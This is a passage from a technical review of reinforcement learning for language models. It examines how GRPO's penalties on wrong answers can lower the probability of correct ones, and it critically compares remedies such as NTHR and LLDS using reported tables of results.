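Deng and colleagues address this by weakening the penalty on selected tokens in wrong answers. They give each token in a wrong answer a score, the negative token hidden reward (NTHR), which sums the product above over all tokens of the group's correct answers. They weaken the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they score the correct answers' tokens in the same way, which measures the correct answers' influence on one another, then average the scores within each answer and take the lowest average. In the full training runs, they multiplied the penalty on the selected tokens by $2\,|0.5 - p|$, where $p$ is the fraction of answers in the group that are correct. This halves the penalty when two of eight answers are correct and removes it when four are.

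In the single-update experiment, which removed the penalty on the selected tokens completely, NTHR increased the change in log-probability for every question. Sparing the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. The selected tokens were often parts of sound steps, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in the example about primes. Computing the scores took about 4% of training time for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

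The table shows average accuracy on the five tests. DeepScaler is a harder set of training problems.

| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
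| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

NTHR scores best in every row, but almost all of the gain comes from the two smallest tests. Over the five runs, it averaged 3.4 points more than GRPO on AIME and 4.5 more on AMC, or about one problem out of 30 and two out of 40. On the three larger tests, the average differences were +0.6, 0.0 and −1.0. NTHR clearly raises the probability of correct answers, but these results are weak evidence that it makes a model better at mathematics.

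*TTPO* (2026) applies GRPO's update only to wrong answers, which makes the problem harder because it removes the push up on correct answers that normally offsets penalties on correct steps in wrong ones. It penalises only half of the tokens in each wrong answer, favouring unlikely tokens at points where the model was confident about what should come next. This spares most correct steps, which tend to be likely tokens. But penalising an unlikely token when the model is confident also causes the strongest squeezing, so the rule helps only if the most likely token at that point is a good one.

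### Why this is a weaker finding than displacement

Deng and colleagues call their finding lazy likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs for a correct answer $y^+$ if

$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that may be zero or positive. With a positive $\epsilon$, the definition includes correct answers that became slightly *more* likely. Likelihood displacement in DPO requires an actual fall. The GRPO measurements also cover one update at a time from the untrained model, so they do not show whether the falls would accumulate over a whole run.

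A small gain in the probability of a correct answer may not be a fault. In a follow-up paper, *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) reinterpret it as exploration, since it leaves more probability for other answers that could also be correct. They extended the token score to correct answers and found that a few tokens with large scores dominate training. Updating only on those tokens worked about as well as ordinary GRPO.

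They then changed the weights on these tokens in both directions. Giving more weight to the tokens that raise the probability of the sampled correct answers improved accuracy when the model gave its single most likely answer, while giving more weight to those that hold it back improved the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. The better direction therefore depends on how people will use the model.

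### Collapse in search agents

GRPO training often collapses suddenly when models are learning to use a search engine. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this collapse to lazy displacement, specifically to falling probabilities of correct answers.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions, trained on factual questions. The model writes a search query, reads the passages the search engine returns, and either searches again or answers. Only the final answer earns a reward. The passages stay in the model's context, but the loss covers only the text the model wrote.

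In the run described in detail, the log-probability of correct responses declined in three phases. At first it hardly changed while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120 it fell slowly, and the reward kept rising. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and the reward began to fall. All four models collapsed within 300 steps.

They also repeated the single-update measurement at different points in training, using questions from the first 50 in the training set. Between steps 120 and 140, correct responses became less likely for more than half of the questions that had both correct and incorrect responses.

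Deng and colleagues describe a "death spiral". As responses become less likely, each push on them becomes stronger, as it does under gradient ascent. Stronger pushes on wrong responses further lower the probability of similar correct ones. The model's predictions became much more spread out before the collapse. Squeezing at a confident position would have concentrated them, so it cannot be the main process here.

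The responses in a group have a lot in common. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response did. The first query also lost probability faster than the text that followed it. Deng and colleagues conclude that GRPO was penalising correct searches because of later mistakes.

That cannot be the full explanation, because a group's advantages add up to zero. If every response in a group opened with the same query, the updates to that query's probability would cancel. If all of the correct responses but only 60% of the wrong ones opened with it, the net update would raise its probability. The fall in probability more likely comes from similar but not identical text, or from updates on other questions, both of which act through shared parameters.

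Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty whenever the total log-probability of a query or answer has fallen since the model wrote it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLDS}}$$

The penalty adds up the falls for the tokens that lost probability and divides by the total number of tokens. It is zero at the first update on each batch because no token's probability has changed yet. Each batch allowed two updates, so the penalty could act only at the second.

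Without the penalty, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed around step 200. With $\lambda$ at 0.01 it collapsed around step 220, and with $\lambda$ at 0.2 it was still training normally at step 500. The next table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question sets.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
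| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

The relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B is 37.1%. For Qwen2.5-3B, Deng and colleagues report a gain of 45.2%, from a variant that scored 0.440. The gain is 41% over the 0.312 baseline in their table. The 45.2% figure matches a baseline of 0.303, their score for GRPO trained on only one of the two question sets. The variant that scored 0.440 also puts less weight on preserving the final answer, to encourage the model to search more than once. Most of its gain came from that change, since LLDS alone reached 0.360.

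The results show that LLDS prevents the collapse, but the cause is less clear. LLDS protects every response whose advantage is not negative, including wrong responses from groups where all were wrong. It therefore limits falling probabilities in general, which could also help if the collapse had another cause. Other researchers have attributed the collapse to small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, or to extreme probability ratios on unlikely wrong responses. PPO was more stable in comparable set-ups, perhaps because its critic can give different tokens in the same response different advantages.

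*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) comes closest to a separate confirmation. It tracked Llama3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B through reinforcement learning on three agent tasks: household chores in a text world, online shopping and search. The log-probability of valid action sequences either declined gradually after an early improvement or collapsed late in training. It fell most sharply for the Llama model on the shopping task. These results extend the pattern to another model family and to tasks other than search, but in even smaller models.

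### A few sampled errors

*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) proposes another cause, for tasks such as formally verified programming where correct outputs are rare. Suppose a question has 256 equally likely outputs and only one is correct. A group of eight then has about a 97% chance of containing no correct output, and the model learns nothing from such a group. In a group with one correct output, each of the seven wrong ones gets a downward push of 1/8. If training could use all 256 outputs, each wrong one would get a push of only 1/256.

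Each sampled error therefore gets 32 times the push, and the other 248 get none. Yang argues that the model then learns to avoid the specific errors it has made rather than wrong outputs in general, and that correct outputs resembling those errors lose probability.

The factor of 32 holds for a single group but not on average. A given wrong output appears in only 7 out of 255 such groups, so its average push is about 0.0034, slightly less than 1/256 (about 0.0039). The concentration is sampling noise, but it could still do harm when informative groups are too rare for the noise to average out. Yang calls the mechanism plausible rather than proven, and notes that the experiments cover one verifier, one 3-billion-parameter model and single training runs.

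*ANCORA* also misdescribes the earlier finding. Yang writes that Deng and colleagues showed that groups containing only wrong answers lower the probability of correct answers that the model did not sample. Deng and colleagues used only questions with both right and wrong answers, and they tracked the correct answers that the model had sampled. A group with only wrong answers has zero advantages, as Yang notes, so it could not have caused the effect. The earlier measurements therefore do not test Yang's hypothesis, which concerns a different situation.

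The largest model discussed here is Kimina-Prover, a theorem prover with 72 billion parameters trained with GRPO. Yang reports that its developers saw an early "format collapse" and responded by randomly discarding some samples with negative advantages. This suggests that negative gradients can destabilise large models too, but it does not show that correct answers lost probability. The direct measurements of this probability come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

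### Training on only right or only wrong answers

In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training on correct answers alone did not work best, though it should have if negative gradients mostly did harm. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
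|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, correct at one tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only on correct answers improved accuracy on the first attempt but left the model unable to solve some MATH problems that it could previously solve in 256 attempts. Training only on wrong answers avoided this loss. The AIME results with 256 attempts are less informative, because neighbouring scores differ by only one or two problems out of 30.

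Zhu and colleagues explain the success with a formula in which the push down on a sampled token of probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which would be small for both very likely and very unlikely tokens. But the loss they trained with divides by the token's probability at sampling, so the push at the first update is proportional to $1-p$. For a sampled token with probability 0.01, this gives a push of 0.99, whereas the formula gives 0.0099. The formula describes the average effect of sampling but understates the push when the model produces an unlikely token. Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone. Including correct answers at one tenth of the weight prevented the decline.

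A retest on more models supports a narrower conclusion. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared training on correct answers, on wrong answers and on both. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on either kind alone improved the reward, but less than training on both. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind alone damaged its reasoning.

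When trained only on wrong answers, Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters. Sampling from the current model therefore does not always prevent the kind of collapse that gradient ascent causes in unlearning. Training only on correct answers also went badly at first, because the model learned to guess the result without working through the problem.

Tang and colleagues also varied the relative weight of correct and wrong answers when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Validation results were best when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones, relative to the standard method. Strengthening the penalty on likely tokens in wrong answers made the model's predictions more varied, while strengthening it on unlikely tokens made them more concentrated. The squeezing calculation predicts the same pattern, so the effect seems to occur in reinforcement learning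 too.

Nearly correct answers may also be the most useful ones to penalise. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and it trains a separate model to write plausible mistakes for this purpose. This is compatible with the damage Deng and colleagues found. A near miss shares most of its steps with a correct answer, so penalising every step lowers the correct answer's probability, but it also shows more precisely than a random error which step was wrong.
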